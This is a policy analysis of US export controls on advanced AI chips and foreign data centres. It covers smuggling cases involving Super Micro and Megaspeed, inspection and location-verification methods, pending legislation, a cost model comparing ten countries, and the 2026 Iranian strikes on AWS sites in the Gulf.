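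A site that only ever runs open-weight models will gain little from shielded rooms, and requiring them at every site could push smaller buyers towards less demanding suppliers. Developers should decide which models a site may hold before they design it, then build for the most sensitive one.

In Abu Dhabi, structural changes to the first two buildings would now be retrofits, but designers can still plan better protection for most of the other 4.8 gigawatts. They have little official guidance. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, but the American Security Project found in June 2026 that the government had not yet produced them.

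## Can Washington check that the requirements are kept?

US officials can check whether chips are still where the buyer promised to keep them if they send enough inspectors or use the chips themselves to verify their location. Learning who rents those chips is much harder. Officials depend almost entirely on operators and their auditors to tell them whether promises about staff vetting or network defences are being kept.

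### What each failure leaves behind

An owner or operator can break its promises in three ways. It can move chips off the site, let a barred customer use them over a network, or neglect the security measures it agreed to.

| Failure | Evidence that would reveal it | Who can gather it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leave the site | A count of serial numbers, customs records, a location check | BIS inspectors, the owner, the chip maker, customs officers |
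| A barred customer rents the chips | Contracts, ownership records, payments, account logs | The operator, its bank, investigators with legal access to the records |
| The operator neglects security | Audits, test break-ins, vetting files, incident reports | Outside assessors, the operator's own staff |

Missing chips are the easiest violation to detect, because each chip has a serial number and a thorough count will come up short. Use by a barred customer is harder to detect, because every chip is still in place and an inspector can't tell from a count who was logged in. Neglected security may show no sign until a thief exploits it.

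BIS agents cannot search a building in another country without the host government's permission. A buyer has little reason to cooperate unless it wants more chips or has accepted inspections as a licence condition.

### How many chips have gone astray

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but this is very uncertain. The high end of its range is more than five times the low end.

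A higher-profile claim deserves less weight. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited an allegation by Culper Research that China drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Culper is a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall. Its figure also combines smuggling with business through South-east Asian intermediaries, and renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time.

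Prosecutors have probably reached only a small part of the trade. The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that under the Trump administration it had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. If that means $3 billion, and each chip with its share of a server costs $40,000, the cases cover about 75,000 chips:

$3,000,000,000 ÷ $40,000 = 75,000

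That is about 11% of Epoch AI's median. The true share could be higher, because one of the newest chips counts as several H100s.

Nvidia now accepts that smuggling happens. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one Nvidia system weighs nearly two tons (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

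### The Super Micro charges

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that the men, including a co-founder of the company, conspired to send restricted servers to China.

Warren's letter puts the sum at about $510 million, while Reuters wrote of billions of dollars' worth of servers. Prosecutors may have traced only some of the sales all the way to China, which would explain the gap.

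If the allegations are true, the failure began inside the seller. Export rules rely on sellers to question suspicious buyers, but a senior insider who wants the sale to go through can answer those questions falsely. Prosecutors also allege that the group deceived auditors checking the servers. An announced visit to a warehouse is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless the auditors test the machines.

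Warren criticised Nvidia for still listing Super Micro as a partner in June. Dropping a large server maker over charges against individuals would have hurt many honest customers, but Nvidia could have demanded independent audits instead.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was once part of a Chinese gaming business. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation in 2023, and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia. The US government suspects the company of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

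The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

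#### What inspectors found

US officials have not published the results of the June 2025 check. Malaysian officials have visited data centres where Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space, but they have published no findings either. Teoh reports that Malaysia's trade ministry called such visits regular monitoring and said they should not be taken as clearing the company.

The most detailed public account comes from Nvidia. Huang told the Senate that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes and that Nvidia met resistance when it tried to examine certain units, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on its no-ship list.

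Servers often arrive before a hall is ready for them, so unopened boxes do not prove smuggling. But they make a check harder, because an inspector has to open them to confirm what is inside. Resisting an inspection is more suspicious, but a customer might also object to a supplier inspecting machines that hold other companies' data. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

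#### The sums at issue

The US government has not said how many chips it suspects Megaspeed of diverting or what they were worth (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Press reports put the company's purchases of Nvidia technology in the billions of dollars. Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from the landlord DayOne, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

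At 50,000 leading chips per 100 megawatts, that site could hold about 9,000 chips, which would cost $450 million even at $50,000 each. A perfect count there would still leave most of the chips in a multibillion-dollar purchase to be found at other sites.

Bloomberg also reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. That suggests the export controls failed somewhere, but the link alone doesn't show that the chips passed through Megaspeed.

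#### Nvidia's defence

Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly supplied smugglers. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls.

His defence depends on what Nvidia believed, which matters legally. Under BIS guidance cited in Warren's letter, a seller who proceeds despite unexplained warning signs risks being treated as if it knew of the violation. Investigators will therefore want to know what warnings Nvidia had before June 2025, and whether a four-day approval left enough time to look for any.

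#### Why the blacklisting took so long

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had happened. The listing came 17 months after the on-site check. During those months Nvidia's refusal to sell was voluntary, and another supplier could have chosen to sell.

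Officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, so the delay had little to do with detection. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to act. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. According to 黃, the New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators. Commerce officials denied that senior staff had interfered.

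Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing blocked sales of chips made abroad, because BIS had left out a footnote it often uses for that purpose. BIS replied that its existing rules covered all advanced AI chips, wherever they were made.

#### Inquiries open in December 2026

Several governments are investigating the affair, but they have not always worked together. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during its 2025 investigation. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that neither country had formally asked Malaysia for help.

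| Who is investigating | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice and Commerce departments | Possible crimes and export violations by Megaspeed | Joint statement on 17 November, with no charges announced |
| US House | Nvidia's business dealings and national security | More than 11 hours of closed-door questioning of Huang on 1 December |
| Senate Banking Committee | Smuggling and Nvidia's compliance | Authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December |
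| Singapore | Megaspeed and other companies | Investigation continuing |
| Malaysia | Whether Megaspeed's chips left the country, and if so whether legally | Trade ministry checking with customs |

AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports on Malaysia's check. Customs records can show a company's declared exports, but smugglers don't usually declare theirs, so investigators will also need to find the chips.

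### Inspectors and sites

BIS has few people to send. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one covered all of South-east Asia and Australia. These officers also check machine tools, aircraft parts and other controlled goods, so AI chips take up only part of their time. BIS may have added posts since 2025.

Malaysia alone would keep the regional officer busy. Teoh puts the country's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. If every tenant leased 18 megawatts, as Speedmatrix did, there would be about 78 leases:

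1,400 ÷ 18 ≈ 78

If each visit took a week, including travel and paperwork, and the officer worked 44 weeks a year, visiting every site in Malaysia once would take 21 months, with no time for Singapore or Thailand.

A similar calculation gives a rough figure for the rest of the world. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold as of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts. Roughly 18% of compute is outside the United States and China, which makes 5.4 gigawatts, or 300 sites of 18 megawatts each. A dozen officers would each have 25 sites. If two people spent a week at each site once a year, BIS would need about 14 full-time inspectors.

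The estimate leaves out everything installed in 2026, and a gigawatt campus would take much longer than a week to inspect. But even if BIS needed five times as many inspectors, all 70 would cost very little compared with the value of the chips. Congress could fix the staff shortage fairly easily, but getting host governments to admit inspectors at short notice would be harder.

Inspectors also don't have to count every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing and an inspector checks 60 places at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong is:

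0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

If 5% of a site's chips were missing, an inspector who checked a sample of 60 would detect the loss about 95% of the time, whether the site was supposed to hold 9,000 chips or 90,000. Detecting a 1% loss with the same confidence would require a sample of about 300. The method works only if the inspector chooses the sample, reads each chip's identity electronically and gives the owner no time to borrow replacements.

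### What customer checks catch

Sellers can stop a bad deal before the chips ship, which is far easier than recovering them. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for servers supposedly going to Thailand. The sale fell through after a California chip maker tried and failed to verify who would use the chips in 600 of the servers. In April 2024, one of the defendants allegedly signed a certificate naming another Thai company as the user of 500 more servers, but that deal also failed.

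A signed certificate is easy to produce, so it proves little. The useful step in the Thai case was the chip maker's attempt to verify the customer independently. But sellers lose revenue when they turn a buyer away, and the buyer can try another seller. Such checks would be more reliable if the government prosecuted sellers who ignored obvious warnings and if sellers shared a list of rejected buyers.

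Checks at the time of sale don't show who rents the chips later. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. At a site with 9,000 GB200s, that limit would allow about 4,400 chips to serve Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule requires a licence above roughly 300 chips. An operator could therefore meet Nvidia's requirements and still break US rules, unless Nvidia tightens its limit.

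Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users, and industry sources estimate that about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. To verify the customers, an inspector would need to get the operator's contracts and payment records and then trace who owned each customer. A licence that requires operators to keep these records and show them on request would help more than further visits to the server halls.

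Landlords and banks can apply pressure faster than regulators. Malaysiakini reports that DayOne began contacting lenders on 24 November, the day after the blacklisting, and is moving to end Speedmatrix's lease. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that no lender would deal with a company once the United States began investigating it. That gives operators a strong reason to screen customers, though it could also harm a company that turns out to be innocent.

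### Audits, reporting and fines

An outside audit is the main way to check promises about security inside a site. An assessor can compare vetting files with entry records, or hire specialists to attempt a break-in. The result depends heavily on who chooses the assessor and who sees the report. Megaspeed's census may be accurate, but the company is paying for it while under criminal investigation. BIS could trust an audit more if it approved the assessor and received the full findings directly.

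The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used audits as part of a penalty. Its *News and Updates* (2026) describes a February settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment that had shipped machines to a blacklisted Chinese company. Applied Materials agreed to undergo several audits of its export compliance and to submit annual certifications to BIS. A foreign data centre could accept similar terms as a condition of its licence.

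Reporting duties can alert officials between audits. Huang told the Senate that he could not immediately confirm whether Nvidia had shared its concerns about Megaspeed with the Commerce Department in June 2025. Commerce was already investigating, so any failure to report may have made little difference. If officials had not yet noticed the customer, such a failure could delay them by months. A rule requiring chip makers to report every buyer they cut off for suspected diversion would close that gap at little expense.

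Fines give companies a reason to comply only if the chance of being caught is high enough. Applied Materials paid about $252 million on shipments worth $126 million, twice their value and the most the law allows. For a smuggler, the expected fine is:

expected fine = chance of being caught × 2 × value of the goods

If smuggling earns a profit of 30% of the goods' value, the expected fine outweighs the profit only when the chance of being caught and fined exceeds 15%. Prison sentences also deter people within reach of US courts. The fine does little to deter a foreign shell company with no assets for BIS to seize.

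A company that reports its own mistakes can expect more lenient treatment. Bosch, a German manufacturer, disclosed its unlicensed shipments to Huawei and paid about $36 million, half the value of the goods. Such leniency could persuade an honest operator to report a missing server or a badly screened customer, if officials apply it consistently.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification lets officials or chip makers check where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to it and sends the signature back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time shows the farthest the chip could be from the server.

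Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server. It is probably within 500, because light travels about a third more slowly through fibre-optic cable than through a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 13 milliseconds proves that the chip is not there or anywhere farther away, such as Shanghai.

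Delays can make a chip look farther from the server than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so the server has to try again or another server nearby has to run the check. Using several servers in different cities can narrow down the area where the chip could be.

The method is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building in Johor it is in. It works less well near a border. For example, a server in Hong Kong could not easily distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one in neighbouring Shenzhen. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

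A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond, so a single missed response doesn't prove a violation. But if a thousand chips stopped responding in the same week, inspectors would know which sites to visit. This would be a much better use of a dozen officers than visiting sites in rotation. The most secure research sites would need a different arrangement because their chips have no outside connection. Inspectors could install a sealed timing device inside the building and read its records on each visit.

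Location verification would have been useful in the Megaspeed case, where investigators want to know whether chips left South-east Asia. But it does not reveal barred customers, because a chip in Johor has the same location whether a local hospital or a Chinese developer is renting it.

### Nvidia's objections to built-in controls

Nvidia has opposed laws that would require controls inside its chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that a hidden means of access or a remote "kill switch" would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He pointed to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government design that gave officials a way to read encrypted calls and turned out to have security flaws. Nvidia also fears that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. A few days before Reber made his argument, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain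 alleged tracking features in one of its chips.

The argument is strong against a kill switch. An attacker who gained control of one could shut down hospitals and banks as well as smugglers, and a host government would have good reason to fear that the United States might use it in a dispute. A location check doesn't need the power to shut chips down. The chip only has to sign a number, and it already has a key for proving its identity in confidential computing.

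The concern about trust is harder to answer, because a buyer in Paris may not care about the technical difference. Nvidia could publish the code so customers could confirm that it sends nothing else, and the host country could run the trusted server jointly with the United States. Some buyers would still object, but a buyer that refuses to show that its chips are in the right country also gives officials a reason to look more closely.

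Nvidia has since weakened its own argument that such checks aren't feasible. Huang told the Senate that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, software to help detect and prevent smuggling. When Nvidia first described this kind of software in December 2025, the software was optional and could estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's messages.

An optional tool mostly attracts customers with nothing to hide. BIS could make the software a condition of export licences without a new law. It could start with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and the five countries covered by the November rule, then use the results to decide whether the check should be built into the hardware.

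### What Congress may require

Congress has been considering since 2025 whether to require location verification by law. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton first introduced it that May, would have required it on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS about credible signs of diversion or tampering.

By 24 November 2026 the Chip Security Act was on course to be added to the annual defence bill, with support from leading AI developers including OpenAI, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*. The AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment, were also on course to be added. Senator Pete Ricketts had separately proposed a bill to force the Commerce Department to decide within 30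 days whether to blacklist Megaspeed, but BIS blacklisted the company before the bill could pass.

A six-month deadline would suit software better than hardware, because chip designs take years to change. A software check could also cover many chips already in use, but their owners would have to install it. It would not cover chips already smuggled into China, because nobody there would have a reason to run it.

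The reporting duty may be as valuable as the technology, because BIS would learn of chip makers' suspicions early. But neither measure would show whether an operator vets its technicians or rents to a front company. BIS would still need regular audits and access to customer records to check that, and it can't demand these from operators that need no licence.

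## Should the most advanced AI computing be built abroad at all?

The United States already has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so it could keep its most advanced data centres at home and serve foreign customers over a network. A data centre in Texas needs no foreign inspectors, agreement with a host government or missile defences. Advocates of building abroad reply that the United States can't add electricity fast enough, that some customers need compute inside their own borders, and that partners can help pay for the data centres.

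### Power and opposition in the United States

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres worldwide will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. To keep a three-quarters share, the United States would need about 75 gigawatts. Its share of the chips sold as of 2025 needs roughly 22. The increase of about 50 gigawatts would equal all the round-the-clock generating capacity the country added between 2000 and 2023, by one estimate.

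In 2023, connecting a new power source to the US grid took an average of five years, up from less than two years in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Many developers avoid this wait by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, but GE Vernova has sold out of turbines through 2028.

Local opposition to data centres is also growing. Brookings notes that some counties already have moratoriums on new sites and that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with bipartisan support. Residents object to how much electricity and water the sites use and how few jobs they create. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that technology companies may turn to Latin America. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) urges policymakers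 and companies to win public support before the US lead in AI shrinks.

The federal government has limited power over this. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, a law for expanding industries that national defence relies on. They covered grid equipment and large energy projects (Sofi 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). Such measures may produce more transformers, but developers still need a county's permission to build.

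Still, many of the limits come from rules that Americans could change. Texas connects new power plants in two to three years, while other states typically take five to seven. Texas is faster because its grid operator lets plants start before every upgrade is complete and cuts their output when lines are overloaded. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an International Energy Agency finding that the United States and the EU could together accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those centres could reduce their use of the grid 1% of the time.

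Building abroad therefore hedges against political opposition in the US as much as it addresses a physical shortage. But it may only move that opposition overseas, as the November protests in the Philippines suggest. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) favour global partnerships in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, but they also want companies and elected officials to rebuild trust in AI at home.

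### Nearby customers and foreign money

Soliman (2026), a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, calculates in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that a signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 milliseconds from the US East Coast. Soliman says this difference determines whether a service feels instant.

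That is an exaggeration for a chatbot. If an answer takes ten seconds to write, saving 150 milliseconds shortens the wait by 1.5%. The saving could matter a great deal for a factory robot or live translation, where the software has to respond many times a minute.

Legal requirements are a stronger reason to build locally. Many countries require certain data, such as health records, to stay within their borders, however fast the connection to a data centre in Virginia. A German hospital bound by such a rule couldn't use a site in Abu Dhabi either, so these rules favour many modest sites over a few enormous ones.

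Foreign partners can also bring capital. Soliman puts the cost of one gigawatt of AI compute at $30–50 billion, which implies $150–250 billion for the full Abu Dhabi campus. Under many Gulf agreements, the host country's funds provide the money and American companies take less of the risk. But the same funds can invest in data centres in Texas, and the UAE has promised to do so.

None of these customers needs frontier training to happen nearby, because a developer can train a model in one country and serve it from another. The only reasons to put the most advanced work abroad are the shortage of electricity in the United States and the need for capital.

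### Carnegie's model of a 100-megawatt site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment to compare the value of the same data centre in ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. The modelled data centre has 100 megawatts of capacity and Nvidia GB200 chips, and a hyperscaler pays for it with its own cash.

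For each country, the model adds up the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes over twelve years. It assumes that a GB200 initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time, that the rental price falls as newer chips appear, and that the operator replaces its chips every four years. At the end of the twelve years, the model values the business at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It discounts future money by about 6% a year, because a dollar next year is worth less to an investor than a dollar today.

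The model's main result is that speed matters more than the cost of power or taxes.

| Change to a 100-megawatt US site | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
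| Hot climate, compared with Finland's | $60 million |

The discount rate seems to explain most of the cost of delay. If every payment arrives a year later, the value of the project falls by:

1 − (1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ 5.7%

That is close to the model's figure of about 5.5%. A company that wanted a 10% return would lose about 9% from the same delay. An AI developer could lose still more, because it would also train its next model later than its competitors.

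#### How fast each country builds

By the paper's estimates, the UAE takes about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips. The United States takes 24, Britain 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The American figure is the average of 18 months for a site with its own power and 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection. These estimates exclude the search for land and the earliest permits.

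The UAE ranks first, with a site worth 3.5% more than an American one. The United States is second, Finland third, Canada fourth, India fifth and Germany last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, while building nine months faster would put it first.

This also shows how close the leading countries are. A US site that loses about 5.5% of its value falls behind Finland, Canada and India, so all three are within about 5.5% of a US site that opens on time. In the model, a company that chose Finland over the UAE would give up less than 9% of the project's value. A government or a cautious board might accept that loss for a safer location.

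#### How far to trust the ranking

The paper's timelines are estimates based on finished projects, announced projects and judgement. It reports moderate to high confidence in the American figure and less in the others. Its estimate for India's grid relies heavily on two projects by one company. The UAE's two-month advantage is too small to mean much given this uncertainty.

The assumption that a chip earns the same amount in every country matters even more, because 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5% in the model. At that rate, rental prices only 2% higher in the United States would cancel out the UAE's lead. In the paper's check of cloud prices, an older generation of chips cost 23% more to rent in South Korea than in most of the other countries. If a Korean site could charge that much more throughout its life, it would probably move from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

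The model also measures what a site is worth to its owner. It leaves out losses from the theft of AI model weights or interference by a host government, because those would fall largely on other people. It is good evidence that companies will pay a lot for speed, but it doesn't help much in deciding where the United States should want them to build.

### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network of democracies that would build, use and govern advanced AI together, without a formal organisation or agreement on every issue. They prefer this to the United States building everything at home or relying on the Gulf. Canada could offer hydropower, Australia solar energy, and northern Europe wind power and a cool climate. Spreading sites across several countries would also mean that no single group of voters had to accept them all.

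Members would speed up approval of one another's investments, report AI incidents in a common format and work together on safety research. The United States could also give them better access to chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for its top tier. This time it would negotiate the terms, including security standards for data centres, with allies to give the arrangement a better chance of lasting.

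The Gulf's electricity supply supports this plan, because the region could power a few five-gigawatt campuses but not most of the world's AI. The Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States. A five-gigawatt campus running constantly would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5% of the Gulf's total.

Speed is the plan's main weakness. Building in Germany takes 20 months longer than in the UAE, and by the model's US figures even an 18-month delay costs $877 million for each 100 megawatts. Companies won't accept a loss like that just to build in a democracy. Germany would have to shorten its approvals, or US officials would have to make chips harder to get elsewhere, though Finland and Canada need much less help.

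Building in close allies' countries also creates a legal problem, because most buyers there need no licence to which BIS could attach security conditions. The coalition would therefore put sensitive sites under the governments Washington trusts most, where it has the least legal power over them. Negotiated standards could fix this, but allies might ask why they should accept new conditions on chips they can already buy freely.

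### What the United States gives up

#### Scarce chips

CNAS found in May 2026 that chip production was limiting the buildout, so every export involves a trade-off. Feith told the Senate that US companies would produce an estimated 6.9 million leading chips in 2026. The 500,000 Nvidia chips a year reportedly planned for the UAE would equal about 7% of that total. A partner of Amazon's cloud business said that people don't realise how scarce AI compute is (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

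Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has named power as his company's biggest problem. If he is right, some chips kept in the United States would sit in a warehouse. If an American site will be six months late and one in Finland is ready now, sending the chips to Finland gains six months of use, or an eighth of their useful life of about four years. If the American site is also ready, the only gain from exporting the chips is whatever advantage the foreign location offers.

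How much the United States loses by putting chips abroad also depends on who controls them. An American company can use its chips in Finland to serve customers in Ohio, so the United States loses little. When BIS lets a Gulf company buy chips for itself, that company decides who gets to use them.

#### Leverage for the host

Brookings warns that host countries could gain leverage over American decisions, because a developer that depends on a foreign site can't quickly replace it. In a dispute over trade or arms sales, a host could delay permits, raise electricity prices or threaten to close the site. Brookings compares this with US dependence on Taiwan for chips and adds that Washington might have to promise to defend foreign data centres.

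Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a host could have this power with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute, if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. Five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi would be about 5% of the 100 gigawatts they expect AI to use by 2030.

Carrying out such a threat would also hurt the host, which would lose tax revenue and future investment and still depend on American companies for new chips and updated models. A short interruption is therefore more believable than a permanent seizure. The operator of a public chatbot could send requests to another site during an interruption, but a developer in the middle of training its next model would have far fewer options, since few other clusters are large enough and those are usually busy.

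The host's ordinary legal power to demand data, which even close allies have, is a further concern.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March, in the early days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. But Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the site deliberately, to learn how it supported enemy military and intelligence work.

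The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire-fighting ruined more equipment. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. A data centre is an easy target because its cooling equipment and generators usually stand in the open. An attacker who destroys enough chillers can shut down the chips without hitting the halls that hold them.

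#### Six months offline

AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power and network connections, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. On 15 September, six and a half months after the attack, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and was more than the system could withstand.

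Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that the affected sites were still offline. AWS planned to replace the equipment and promised an update in the coming months.

Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, but those who kept their only copy in Bahrain lost it. This is awkward for governments that want all important data to stay at home. A law can allow an encrypted backup in a trusted foreign country, as Estonia does with its "data embassy", a store of government data outside its borders.

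#### Insurance and returns

Many commercial insurance policies don't cover war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. They ran two war scenarios to see how higher costs and delays would affect the UAE's position.

| Scenario | Delay | Extra construction cost, excluding computers | War insurance per year | UAE site compared with a US one |
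|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% more valuable |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% less valuable |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% less valuable |

In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth place. That scenario may still understate the cost of insurance. The quoted price is 5% of the amount covered, which is five times the model's assumption if it is an annual rate. Prices that high may not last long after the fighting stops, but an owner who expects another war within twelve years has to plan for them to return.

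The model also leaves out the cost of the strike itself. By its figures, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so six and a half months offline would cost about $1.3 billion in revenue, not counting repairs.

#### What happened to Gulf projects

The Gulf governments have kept building, with changes. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, cites six people familiar with the plan to disperse the Abu Dhabi campus. According to 何, the first phase, which includes the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, would go ahead with stronger protection from air attack, so planners would probably disperse only the other four gigawatts. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, missile and drone interceptors, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data.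 G42 replied that construction was on schedule.

Soliman reports that the American investor Brookfield confirmed it would continue its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. He found the hyperscalers more cautious in May and said some were waiting to see how the war ended. The Commerce Department seems to have been less worried by November, when it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar.

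### Two readings of the attack

Soliman argues that the strikes failed in their main purpose of frightening investors. The Gulf still has long-term state funding, cheap energy and a good location. He also points to its air defences. Of the 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles Iran had launched by 6 May, 253 drones and 150 missiles hit something. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible".

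Those numbers are less reassuring for a single valuable site. If each drone has a 95% chance of being stopped and an attacker sends 14, the chance of stopping them all is:

0.95^14 ≈ 49%

An attacker with 14 cheap drones would therefore have about an even chance of at least one hit. Dedicated defences around the campus should lower that chance, and one hit might do little harm to a well-built site. But Iran launched thousands of drones, so it could have sent many more than 14 at a target it cared about.

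Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper. Winter-Levy saw the strikes as "a harbinger of what’s to come" and expects other regions to face similar attacks. The Carnegie paper argues that the United States has spent heavily to bring chip manufacturing back from a region where war is possible, and that it would be strange to move its AI computing to another such region.

Soliman uses Taiwan to make the opposite case, as proof that an industry can flourish for decades under threat of invasion. Both points are true. Taiwan's success is encouraging for a government that wants to build a national industry, but it is dangerous for a customer that can't get its chips anywhere else.

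RUSI takes a middle position. It says the reasons for the Gulf's rapid expansion remain, but the strikes added weight to a debate over whether governments should keep treating cloud computing as an ordinary commercial service. Its account of Iran's motives suggests the risk will be hard to remove. Iran probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military used the sites it hit, but hitting them could damage the Gulf's reputation and disrupt daily life either way. Moving military work elsewhere might strengthen a site's legal protection as a civilian building, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with those aims.

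The evidence since May supports Soliman's view that the Gulf would keep building, but it also supports his critics on the danger, because AWS's losses turned out to be permanent and the UAE began redesigning its largest project. Soliman wrote before either became public. Much of his advice, such as spreading capacity over several sites, is close to what Emirati planners are now considering.

### Which work, where and on what terms?

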